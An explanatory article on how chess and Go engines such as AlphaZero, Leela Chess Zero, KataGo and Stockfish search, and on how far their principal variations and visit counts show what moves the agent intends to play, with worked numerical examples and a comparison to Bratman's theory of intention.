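# Search trees as evidence of what game-playing agents intend to play

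## How game-playing agents choose a move, with and without search

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go or StarCraft. Some of them try out possible continuations before every move and record what they tried. Others put the current position through a trained neural network and play the move with the highest output, without keeping such a record. An observer who wants to know how an agent intends to continue is therefore limited, before it moves, by what the agent computes to choose that move.

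### The game tree and minimax

In a game such as chess, where two players move in turn and both see the whole board, the possible continuations form a tree. The current position is the root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, the opponent's replies branch from there, and every path ends in a win, a draw or a loss. One move by one player is called a ply.

A program that could follow every path to its end could value every position by working backwards. A finished game has its result as its value. One ply earlier, the player to move takes the branch with the best result for that player, and the same reasoning carries values up to the root. This procedure is minimax: one player maximises the number that the other minimises. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write it as a single rule, always from the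 viewpoint of the player to move:

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) − γ V\*(f(s,a)) ]

Here s is a position, a is a legal move, f(s,a) is the position after that move, and R(s,a) is the reward for it, which in chess or Go is zero until the game ends. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and programs for board games usually set it to 1. The minus sign turns the opponent's gain into the mover's loss.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reply in two ways, worth +0.6 and −0.4 to White. After the second, Black's replies are worth +0.1 and +0.2. Black would answer the first move with the −0.4 reply, so White's first move is worth −0.4. White does better with the second, which guarantees at least +0.1. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice with less work because it stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined.

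Complete calculation works only for small games. Connect Four has about 10¹² positions, and the solver that Boige and colleagues used as their reference finds the exact value of any of them in under a second. Hex on a 7×7 board, with about 10²² positions, is too large for a general minimax solver, and chess and Go are far larger. Programs for these games stop searching before the game ends and estimate the value of the last position in each line. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of the chess program Stockfish made this estimate by adding up weighted, human-designed features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It examined about 70 million positions a second.

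### The policy network and the value network

The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The program examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, but its neural network made up for the smaller number by supplying better estimates and steering the search towards a few promising moves.

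The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The part called the value network estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The part called the policy network gives each legal move a probability. The two parts share most of their layers and split only near the end. The value network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method, instead outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The program's search needs a single number, and the simplest conversion in its *Alphazero Primer* is to subtract the loss probability from the win probability. A position with a 50% chance of winning, 40% of drawing and 10% of losing therefore has a value of 0.4.

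### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one position at a time. The version now in general use comes from AlphaZero's predecessor, the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes it in full. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), a mean value Q(s,a) and a prior P(s,a), which is the policy network's probability for the move before any search. A simulation is one trip down the tree and back up. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move it played, and AlphaZero ran 800.

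The trip begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score at each position it reaches:

argmaxₐ [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

Q(s,a) is the average of the evaluations the search has so far collected beneath the move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of those visits that went through the move, and c is a constant that weights the second term, a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, and visits to other moves slowly raise it.

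To illustrate the rule, suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to a position with three legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 70 visits and a mean value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.30, 25 visits and a mean value of 0.20. Move C has a prior of 0.10, 5 visits and a mean value of −0.10. The scores are about 0.18 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.07 for C, so the next simulation goes through B. Most earlier visits went to A because of its prior, but the evaluations are starting to shift the search towards B.

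Programs differ in how they value a move without visits, which has no average yet. AlphaZero counts it as a draw, while Leela starts from the value of the parent position and subtracts an amount that grows with the share of the prior already explored. DeepMind's later program MuZero replaces the constant c with a quantity that rises as visits accumulate. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports settings that raise this quantity only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits, so the simple formula is a fair description of MuZero too at that scale.

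Selection ends when the trip reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The program then expands the tree by adding that position, with one branch for each legal move and every visit count at zero. It runs the network once to evaluate the position. The policy output supplies the priors for the new branches, and the value output supplies the estimate. If the game is over, the program uses the result under the rules instead of an estimate. Earlier Go programs, including the first versions of AlphaGo, also played fast games from the new position to the end and counted who won. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and relied on the value output alone.

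In the last step, backing up, the program carries the new value back along the path to the root, switching its sign at each ply because the players alternate. For every move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and recalculates the mean. If the simulation through B in the example returns −0.32 from the mover's point of view, B's mean falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and its count rises to 26.

An average of this sort differs from a minimax value, where a single strong reply determines the value. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks, whose estimates contain occasional large errors, because these errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax passes the largest one up to the root. The drawback is that a strong reply found late changes the average only a little at first. Selection at the opponent's turns also favours the opponent's best moves, so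 the search visits such a reply more and more often. With endless simulations the averages would converge to the minimax values, but real searches stop long before then.

### From visit counts to a move, and back into the network

When the simulations run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits. In the example, a search that stopped at 100 visits would play A. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero instead drew its move at random in proportion to the visit counts. During training it also mixed noise into the priors at the root so that any move might be tried. After each move it kept the part of the tree below the move played, with all its counts, and discarded the rest.

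The visit counts have a second use, as training data. For each position in its games against itself, the program stores the share of root visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities p and value v to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards the distribution of visits, so that 70, 25 and 5 visits become targets of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The policy network therefore learns to predict how a search would spread its attention. Better predictions steer the next search better, that search yields better targets, and the cycle repeats; DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher.

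### Agents that search and agents that do not

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and the open-source Go program KataGo all search with the real rules of the game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position that follows each move, to list the legal moves there, and to recognise when a game has ended. Every position in these programs' search trees could arise in play, and an observer can set it up on a board.

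MuZero runs much the same search inside a learned model, a network that predicts what follows an action and replaces the rules. The positions in its tree are latent states, vectors of numbers that need not correspond to any board. It uses the real game only at the root, to determine which moves are legal.

The remaining agents do not search when they play, but they differ in how they were trained. Leela's policy network, run alone, does not search, but it was trained on the results of search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that its training targets, like AlphaGo Zero's, are the normalised visit counts at the root of searches from self-play. Model-free agents instead learn a policy, a value function or both directly from playing, without an explicit model of the game in which to try out moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite successes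 of this approach in Atari video games (DQN), Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) and StarCraft II (AlphaStar).

During play, the two kinds of network look alike, since each takes in the situation and outputs a move, but their training can still matter a good deal. In an experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept MuZero's network size and amount of training but replaced its search-based training with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the future score of each action. The model-free version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. They conjecture that search supplies a stronger learning signal. The experiment tested only one game and one model-free method.

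Visit counts are an imperfect training target for a network that will play without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) give two reasons in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. The move with the most visits may not be the one that wins most often when no search follows it. The training positions also come from games played with search, while the weaker searchless player reaches different positions. They took a Leela network whose earlier training had used search and trained it further on games against itself without any tree search. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly.

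Agents that look exactly one ply ahead fall between those that search and those that don't. They use the rules to generate each legal move, run the value network on every resulting position, and choose the move whose position the network rates worst for the opponent. Boige and colleagues trained agents of this kind without tree search, and in small solved games the agents' value estimates were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero-style program. Such an agent produces a score for every legal move, but no line of play beyond it.

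### One network, run in several ways

The same network can be used to choose moves with or without search. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes two ways to test Leela's networks without a search tree. One plays the policy network's top move, and the other evaluates every legal move with the value network and plays the best. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both methods with a single Leela network. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the policy method reached 2374. The value method reached 2466 but took roughly twenty times the computation. Leela configurations that used Chessformer networks with full search beat Stockfish to win several online engine tournaments.

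Ratings of searchless play depend on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues cite a searchless agent that was rated 2895 against people in online blitz chess but 2299 in a tournament of engines. Still, in tests for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the policy network of Leela's BT4 model won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100.

AlphaGo Zero gives a cleaner measure of what search adds, because one tournament rated its network with and without search. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network, which simply played its most probable move, reached 3,055. With a gap that large, the raw network would almost never win a game against the full program. Even so, its rating was within 90 points of that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

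An operator can change the number of simulations an agent runs per move. With one simulation per move, MuZero plays directly from its policy network. It still performed well this way on Atari games, where the gains from search stopped at around 100 simulations. In Go, it kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. An observer who has a network of this type can therefore produce a search tree for any position, even if the network normally plays without search. The tree shows what the network and search choose together, which may differ from the move the network would play alone.

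## What the principal variation and the visit counts record

When a program moves, its search tree may hold millions of positions, too many for anyone to read. Programs therefore condense the tree into one line of play, the principal variation, and a few numbers for each candidate move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Principal Variation* defines the line as the moves that a program considers best and therefore expects to be played. Minimax and MCTS programs extract this line differently, and the score printed beside it means something different in each.

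### Two definitions

In minimax search, the principal variation is the line in which each player chooses their best move according to the values the search has carried up the tree. The program can assemble this line as it searches. Whenever it finds a move better than the best so far in a position, it records that move, followed by the best line found beneath it, and passes the result to the position one ply above. When the search ends, the root holds the complete line.

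Minimax carries a value up the tree unchanged except for its sign, so the score at the root is the program's evaluation of the last position in the principal variation. If a program reports +0.1 for a line of 20 plies, an observer can play out those plies and examine the position that the program evaluated at +0.1.

MCTS programs usually build the principal variation by starting at the root and following the most-visited move at each position until the tree ends. The score is the mean of all the evaluations beneath the first move, including those of replies that the printed line leaves out.

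The two definitions can give different lines for the same tree. Suppose a White move has 100 visits. The first visit evaluated the position right after the move at +0.3. Of the rest, 60 went through Black's reply X, with a mean of +0.3 for White, and 39 through reply Y, with a mean of −0.2. Black does better with Y, so minimax applied to these values would report Y as the reply and −0.2 as the score. The MCTS program reports X, because it has more visits, and a score of about +0.1, the mean of all 100 evaluations. With more simulations, the selection formula would send most visits through Y and the two lines would agree. Until then, the MCTS score may not match the value of any position in the printed line.

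### What an engine prints

Most chess programs report their progress in the text format of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol that connects them to other software. Two posts on the forum TalkChess give examples. Erhard Henkes, replying to Hintze in *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis* (2026), posted Stockfish's output for a common opening position. The user gordonr, in *LC0 and MultiPV* (2023), posted Leela Chess Zero's output for a test position with a hidden winning move. The table shows the top line from each report.

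| Item | Stockfish | Leela | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| multipv | 1 | 1 | Rank of this line among the candidates |
| pv | e1g1 … | c2c4 a3b2 c4c5 … | The principal variation; each move gives the starting square and the destination |
| score cp | 23 | 333 | Score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn |
| wdl | 19 980 1 | (absent) | Chances of a win, draw and loss, in thousandths |
| depth | 39 | 18 | Stockfish: nominal search depth in plies. Leela: average length of a trip down the tree |
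| seldepth | 53 | 46 | Longest line examined, in plies |
| nodes | 696,338,884 | 1,784,778 | Size of the search so far |
| time | 449,472 | 232,988 | Milliseconds spent |

The two programs' scores are not directly comparable. Leela's network does not count pawns, so its 333 is a conversion to the scale that chess players know. Stockfish's second line in the same report was marked "lowerbound", meaning the search had shown only that the move was worth at least the printed score. The depths are not comparable either, because the two programs use "depth" for different quantities.

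Minimax and MCTS programs can both print several candidate lines. A minimax program needs more search time to do this, because it must find an exact score and a line for the second-best move, work that alpha-beta pruning would normally cut short. The extra work is smallest at a depth of one ply. In output at that depth from the chess program Minic, in the forum thread *multipv UCI question*, the program had examined 22 positions when it printed its first line, 43 at the second and 64 at the third. According to Stockfish's FAQ, users should ask for only one line, because more lines weaken the best move found. An MCTS program already stores a visit count and a mean for every root move it has tried, so it can print more lines from the same tree.

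The order of these lines puzzled gordonr. Leela's first line began with c2c4 and scored 333. Its second began with e1c3, a sacrifice that Black accepts at once in the printed line, and scored 2720, effectively a won game. When gordonr stopped the search, a little under four minutes in, Leela chose c2c4. It rated e1c3 far above the other moves from about the third minute but would play it only after about six. Another user, Joerg Oster, explained that Leela ranks moves by visits and that e1c3 did not yet have enough visits.

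### Visit shares and preference

A 79% share of the visits does not mean that the agent has a 79% preference for a move or 79% confidence in it. A calculation with two moves shows why. Move A has a prior of 0.9 and a mean value of 0.50, and move B has a prior of 0.1 and a mean value of 0.60. The constant c in the selection formula is 1.5, and both mean values stay fixed however long the search runs.

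| Total visits | Share of A | Share of B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 21% | A |
| 1,000 | 40% | 60% | B |
| 10,000 | 13% | 87% | B |

B's value is 0.10 higher than A's throughout the search, but A still has more visits at 100 because of its higher prior. The formula gives A a score of 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.9 × √100 / (1 + 79), or 0.669, and B a score of 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √100 / (1 + 21), or 0.668. Because the scores are so close, the next visits are split between the moves in roughly the existing proportion. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the difference in value matters more. The two moves have equal visit counts after about 572 total visits. The program would therefore play A if the search stopped at 500 visits and B if it stopped at 700, although its evaluation of each move would not have changed.

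In later output posted by gordonr, Leela had visited c8c3 330,729 times and c8c4 147,974 times, even though c8c4 had the higher mean value, 0.983 against 0.979. The priors were 29.27% for c8c3 and 9.13% for c8c4, and both moves had a total selection score of 0.99673. gordonr asked why the visits did not eventually match the evaluations. The formula implies that they would, but if the means stayed the same, the counts would become equal only after roughly ten times as many visits. Both moves were almost certainly winning, so the larger count did no harm here, but it could lead a reader to think the search had found c8c3 to be better, when that preference came from the network's prior.

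The prior is easy to check because search does not change it and Leela prints it as P, as Louis Zulli explained in a reply to Ham in *Leela Output*. An observer who has P, the visit count and the mean value for each move can see how much of a move's share of the visits was already present in the prior.

### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit shares approximate. Their result concerns an optimisation problem: among all ways y of dividing the visits between the legal moves, find the one that maximises

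Σₐ y(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / y(a) ), with λ = c · √N / (k + N)

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn according to y, and maximising it alone would put all the weight on the move with the highest Q. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far y departs from the prior P. It is zero when y equals P and grows without limit as the share of visits to a move that the prior supports falls to zero. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the prior, and it depends on the total number of visits N and the number of legal moves k. In machine learning, this kind of penalty is called regularisation.

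The solution has a simple form:

π̄(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the one number, larger than every Q, that makes the shares add up to 1. In the two-move example, λ is 0.147 after 100 visits, 0.047 after 1,000 and 0.015 after 10,000, and the formula produces the shares in the table. At 100 visits, a move to the 13:87 split would raise the average value from about 0.52 to 0.59, but the penalty would be about 0.22, far more than the gain. At 10,000 visits the same departure costs only about 0.02, less than it gains. If A and B had equal values, the formula would return the prior, 90:10, at any number of visits. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, notes the same property of the selection rule.

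AlphaZero's search gives each visit to the move whose extra visit would raise the objective fastest, so the visit counts follow the solution to this problem as it changes, although the search never solves it explicitly. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) explains the link through the selection scores, which are equal for all moves at the optimum, as they were for the two moves in gordonr's output. Grill and colleagues proved that if the solution is fixed, no move's share of the visits differs from its share in the solution by more than (k − 1) / (k + N), where k is the number of moves and N is the number of visits. This bound is about one percentage point for two moves and 100 visits, and 3.5 points for 30 moves and 800 visits.

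In a real search, the solution shifts as the values change. When the search finds a strong continuation, the move's mean value rises before its share of visits does, sometimes many simulations earlier. Grill and colleagues give this delay as one reason to compute move probabilities directly from the values and priors. To test the idea, they modified MuZero to use the exact solution instead of visit shares. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but only slightly better with 50. In short searches, then, the visit counts omit much of the information already in the values.

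The formula also treats each mean as exact, whether it averages 20 evaluations or 20,000. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pull towards the prior but accounts for this uncertainty. Before comparing moves, its method multiplies each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² is the variance that the method assumes for true advantages. The estimated advantage is therefore halved when σ² equals τ². Standard visit counts do not include this correction. Versions of the method improved the aggregate results of an AlphaZero-style program in chess and 9×9 Go.

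### Why the end of a line is weak evidence

The number of visits supporting a line falls at every ply. If 60% of them follow the main move each time, a search of 800 visits leaves 480 after one ply, 288 after two, about 37 after six, about 5 after ten and about 1 after 13.

With so few visits, the search has hardly departed from the policy network. Suppose the choice between A and B came six plies into the line, with 37 visits left. The formula would split those visits about 84:16 between A and B. With 5 visits left, the split would be 88:12, close to the prior of 90:10. The line would continue with A, the worse move, because the policy network favoured it. Leela's top line in the puzzle ran to 34 plies, although the average trip down the tree was only 18. The standard output prints all 34 moves alike and doesn't mark where the visits run low.

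In *Understanding Leela console message*, a user posted console output from Leela, a Go program distinct from Leela Chess Zero, in which the early moves of the principal variation were more stable than the later ones. After 8,333 positions, the line began n16, o15, n15. It began n16, o15, n13 after 19,888 positions and n16, o15, o13 after 31,234. The line in the closing summary ended with a different seventh move from the last line reported before it. These changes occurred even though the estimated chance of winning stayed between 51.2% and 51.7% throughout.

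Minimax lines also weaken towards the end, in their case because the program searches less far beyond the later moves. In a search of fixed depth 20, it looks 19 plies past the first move but only two past the eighteenth. Many programs extend the search in sharp positions, which changes these figures, but the later moves still have less calculation behind them. These figures don't measure how often the players go on to follow such a line.

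### Noise, temperature and the choice of the final move

In self-play, some visits reflect deliberate randomness. KataGo replaces the priors at the root with a mixture of 75% policy network and 25% random noise. A move with an original prior of 0.001 and a noise value of 0.20 therefore starts the search with a prior of about 0.05. KataGo also guarantees each root move it has tried a minimum of √(2 · P · N) visits, regardless of the evaluations, where P is the move's noisy prior and N is the total number of visits. For a prior of 0.05 and 600 total visits, the minimum is about eight. Before training on the counts, KataGo subtracts forced visits that the ordinary formula would not have made, so a log of raw counts differs from the distribution used to train the network.

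The move played in training can also differ from the most-visited one. KataGo picks its move at random, with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the move's own count after that subtraction and T is the temperature, which falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 during the game. If three moves have counts of 70, 25 and 5, a temperature of 0.8 gives them chances of about 76%, 21% and 3%. At 0.2, the first move has a chance of more than 99%. With these counts, KataGo would play a move other than the most-visited one about a quarter of the time early in a training game, and doing so would not mean that its evaluation had changed.

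Even in serious play, agents do not always choose the most-visited move. In its test matches, KataGo chose moves using a lower confidence bound, which is the mean value minus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as visits accumulate. For example, if the evaluations beneath every move have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the margin is twice the standard error, then a move with N visits has a margin of 2 × 0.3 / √N.

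| Move | Visits | Mean value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 0.50 | 0.476 |
| Second | 300 | 0.54 | 0.505 |
| Third | 25 | 0.60 | 0.480 |

The program would play the second move, although the first has the most visits and the third has the highest mean. An observer who knows only the visit counts would predict the wrong move.

In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (2022), Danihelka, Guez and colleagues also changed the search at the root, because AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy network when a search is too short to visit every root move. According to *MiniZero* (2023), the resulting program, Gumbel AlphaZero, first adds a random number to the policy network's raw output for each move and keeps the moves with the highest totals as candidates. It then searches in rounds, dropping the weaker candidates after each round until one remains. With four candidates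 and 32 simulations, each candidate gets four visits in the first round and the two survivors get eight more each in the second, so the final counts are 12, 12, 4 and 4. These counts record when each candidate dropped out, but not how much better one was than another. The program plays the survivor and, according to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), builds its training targets from the values instead of the visits.

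In the search that Frankston and Howard propose, visit counts contain even less information. Their program divides its simulations according to the priors alone, then computes the move probabilities from the values, using the formula of Grill and colleagues. In their worked example, one root move ends the game with a result of 1, and the other leads to a choice between −3 and 2. The priors are equal, so each move receives 501 simulations, but the computed probabilities are 1.6% for the first move and 98.4% for the second. The program strongly prefers the second move despite the equal counts, so visit counts can be interpreted only together with the rules that produced them.

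### Several move orders, one position

Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, which chess players call a transposition. In a plain search tree, each order has its own branch and its own visit counts, so the counts for single moves can understate how much of the search supported a plan that several orders share. Suppose White can play two preparatory moves in either order. If 300 visits begin with one of them, 200 with the other and 350 with an unrelated third move, the third move has the most visits, even though 500 visits went to lines in which White may well make both preparatory moves.

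Some programs merge identical positions, so one position can collect visits through several parents. The position after a move may then have more visits than the number of times the search chose that move from the root. KataGo reports both counts, and Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a software library for reading its output, lists them as separate fields for visits and edge visits. The edge count is the better guide to what the search chose at the root.

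Minimax programs handle transpositions with a table of positions they have already searched. When the search reaches one of these positions again, it can take the stored value and stop. The value is good, but the moves that led to it may be missing, so the printed line breaks off early. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that many programs ignore such matches along the principal variation, or keep a separate table for it, so that they can print a full line. A short line therefore doesn't show that the program stopped calculating there.

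Parallel search has a smaller effect on the tree. To evaluate many positions at once, an MCTS program must start new simulations before earlier ones have returned a value. AlphaZero temporarily counts each unfinished simulation as a loss, which steers the next ones toward other moves. Leela Chess Zero adds the visit but leaves the mean value unchanged until the result arrives. In both programs, pending visits affect the order in which the search explores moves, so two runs on the same position may produce different trees.

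### What the record contains about rejected moves

Alpha-beta search usually rejects a move because of one specific reply. If the program keeps that reply, an observer can see what was wrong with the move, as far as the search depth and the evaluation allow. The stored score is an upper bound on the move's value. A move with a bound of −0.4 may be worth −0.4 or may lose at once, because the search stops examining a move when it finds a reply good enough to reject it.

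MCTS produces no such verdict, and a low count can have several causes, including a low prior. Suppose the policy network gives a move a probability of 0.001, the other moves are all worth 0.50, the search provisionally values unvisited moves at 0.30, and c is again 1.5. After 800 visits the neglected move has a score of only 0.34, so the search has never tried it. It would first do so at roughly 20,000 visits. A count of zero at 800 visits therefore reflects only the low prior from the policy network, not any calculation by the search. The user who posted the Go output asked whether four moves listed at 0% had been refuted. A zero of this kind doesn't answer that, because a program may print 0% for a move it never evaluated.

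A poor evaluation at the first visit can have the same effect. In informal tests, Wu observed that when root noise led KataGo to try a good move, such an evaluation could keep the search from returning to it, and introduced forced visits for this reason. The problem was worse in earlier selective programs, which deleted weak-looking moves after each round. Coulom (2006) pointed out that an inaccurate evaluation could make them delete a good move. AlphaZero's formula never deletes a move. In an example from Frankston and Howard, a program chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, which pay out 60% and 40% of the time. It never abandons the worse machine, although that machine's share of visits falls in proportion to 1/√N. Some visits to a bad move are therefore routine, and a few hundred of them in a long search do not make it a serious candidate.

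A refuted move leaves a different pattern of visits from a neglected one. If a move has 2,000 visits and a mean of −0.3, and 1,800 of those visits went through a single reply, the search has found an answer to the move, subject to any errors in the evaluations. With the same mean but only three visits, the move has barely been explored. The sacrifice in gordonr's puzzle fits neither description, since it had a winning score but the search stopped before giving it more visits. When the record is too sparse to judge a rejected move, an operator can play it on the board and run a new search from the resulting position. The new tree would show how good the move is, but not what the program had computed about it when it chose another.

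## How far a predicted line is a plan

A printed line of 34 plies, like Leela's in the puzzle above, looks like a plan because it sets out each move and reply in order. It might be a record of computation, listing the moves that the search ranked first when it stopped. It might be a forecast of what both players will do. Or it might be a commitment, listing moves that the agent has settled on and will make when its turn comes.

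### Record, forecast and commitment

A record is correct if the program reported its tree accurately, whatever happens later in the game. A forecast is correct only if the players make the predicted moves. A commitment is harder to test, because an agent can make a move it predicted without having been committed to it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of how intending an action differs from predicting or favouring it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On this account, an agent who intends to do something resists reconsidering it, works out the means, and rules out options that conflict with it. For example, someone who intends to catch an early train sets an alarm, turns down a late invitation and does not reopen the question every hour, while someone who merely expects to catch it need not do any of these things.

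Standard game programs have little that corresponds to such an intention. Neither AlphaZero's selection formula nor minimax rewards agreement with the line from the previous turn. If a move from the old line now scores slightly lower than another move, nothing makes the program keep to the old line.

### From the line to an intention

There is still a good argument that the line states what the agent intends to play, in a looser sense of "intends":

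1. The agent plays the first move of the line because of this search.
2. The rest of the line gives the agent's best continuation if the opponent replies as predicted.
3. The agent will choose its next move with the same network and the same rules.
4. The agent will therefore probably continue along the line.

The first move is the part of a predicted line most securely linked to the search, although a search record does not explain every first move. KataGo sometimes draws its training moves at random, and in matches it may choose a move other than the most visited one. Programs also play prepared openings without searching. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took its first nine moves in the second game of that match from an opening book. Its 44th move in the first game reportedly resulted from a bug that left the program unable to select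 a move, so it fell back on a fail-safe.

The predicted replies are less reliable, because the search models the opponent as the agent itself. Minimax scores both players' options with the agent's evaluation. AlphaZero's search uses one network for both players, so the priors at the opponent's turns give the most weight to moves the agent would favour there. The line therefore shows how the agent would play against an opponent with its own judgement. A human opponent would judge positions differently. Even an exact copy of the agent may reply differently, because it starts a full search from the new position, whereas the original search gave that position only part of its visits.

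A wrong prediction need not harm the agent. In the minimax example at the start, White's better move allowed replies worth +0.1 and +0.2 to White. The search predicts the first reply, since it is better for Black. If Black chooses the second, the prediction is wrong but White does better than expected. When the evaluations are accurate, White gets at least the minimax score whatever Black replies, so a program can be right about how good its move is even when it mispredicts the reply.

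Even if the opponent replies as predicted, the agent searches again from a position two plies further on. If each search extends 20 plies ahead, the new one reaches two plies beyond the end of the old one. A refutation at ply 21, which the first search did not reach, can then change the agent's choice, even though the network and the rules are the same.

An MCTS agent can depart from its predicted line even when the opponent follows it and the evaluations stay the same. In the search of 800 visits described earlier, 288 visits reached the position two plies along the main line. Suppose the choice there is between moves A and B from the earlier table, where A has the higher prior and B the higher value. After 288 visits, A has about 64% of them, so the printed line continues with A. When the game reaches this position, an agent that keeps its old tree adds 800 new simulations, for a total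 of 1,088. B now has about 62% of the visits, so the agent plays B.

Bratman holds that intentions resist reconsideration, and these programs come closest to that when they keep the old search tree between moves. A move that led in the last search then starts the next one with more visits, and a close alternative may not overtake it. Programs that discard the tree start each search without this advantage. But programs keep the tree to save computation, and new simulations can overturn the lead without penalty to the agent.

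A predicted line shows only which move the agent currently ranks first if a given position arises. This can be useful to an observer, who in some positions can be almost certain that the agent would play that move. But the agent will not decide on the move until it reaches the position.

Bratman's account allows for people revising their plans, so the fact that they do does not make this standard too strict. People gain from settling some questions in advance because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with others. A chess program can reopen every question at every move, so it may pursue a win persistently without having settled on any particular way to achieve it.

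### A forced mate, a quiet position and an early departure

Suppose a minimax program has proved that White can force mate in three moves. Black has four legal replies to the first move and three to the second, so the game can go twelve ways. The program has found an answer to each, but the principal variation contains only one of the twelve. If Black chose at random, White would always win, but the game would follow the principal variation only about 8% of the time.

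In this position the plan, if there is one, is the complete tree of answers, which game theorists call a strategy. An observer who sees only the printed line can confidently predict the result but not the moves. Even White's moves may differ from the line if several moves force mate. If a program's value network rates every won position close to +1, its evaluations barely favor the shortest win, and it may switch from one winning route to another.

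Quiet positions support the argument much less. One example is the second game between Deep Blue and Kasparov, after Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 on move 37. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) gives a line for this part of the game from the later program Komodo 8. Corbit posted another engine's analysis of 27.7 billion positions in the forum thread *Deep Blue*. The table compares their predictions with the moves listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Q, K and R stand for queen, king and rook, and x marks a capture.

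| | Black | White | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 8's line | Qd8 | Kh2 | Rcb8 | Ra6 |
| Line posted by Corbit | Rcb8 | Ra6 | Qd8 | Kh2 |
| The game | Rxa2 | Qxa2 | Qd7 | Qa7 |

The two engine lines contain the same moves in a different order, so they reach the same position after these four plies. An observer who compared them move by move would find a disagreement at every ply. The order matters little here, and a slightly longer search could easily reverse it.

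Later in both lines, the pieces start to wander. In Komodo 8's line, White's rook goes to a6 and back to a5 on the next move, while Black's king goes to f8 and returns to g8. In the line that Corbit posted, White's queen goes from f2 to a2, a3, a1 and g1, back to f2, and then to a2 again, a route nobody would plan. The program had to list a move at every ply, and where many moves keep the same advantage, the one it lists is weak evidence of what it would play.

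Kasparov left both lines at once by exchanging rooks on a2. Their remaining moves were for a different position, so they no longer predicted anything specific. But both had White advance along the a-file, the column at the left edge of the board, and White's queen did enter Black's position that way in the game. A reader who took only this general idea from the lines would have predicted the game better than one who expected the exact moves. This comparison is limited because neither line came from Deep Blue, the program playing White.

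When an opponent departs from the predicted line, the agent's existing tree may already contain the actual reply and an answer to it, which the agent can reuse. An observer can inspect this part of the tree, but it will probably have been searched less thoroughly than the part that follows the predicted reply.

### How errors compound

Even accurate predictions of single moves add up to a poor prediction of a long line. Suppose, for illustration, that each predicted ply is right 70% of the time when the game has followed the line up to that point. The chance that six predicted plies are all right is then 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

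| Predicted plies | All correct at 70% per ply | All correct at 90% per ply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 6 | 12% | 53% |
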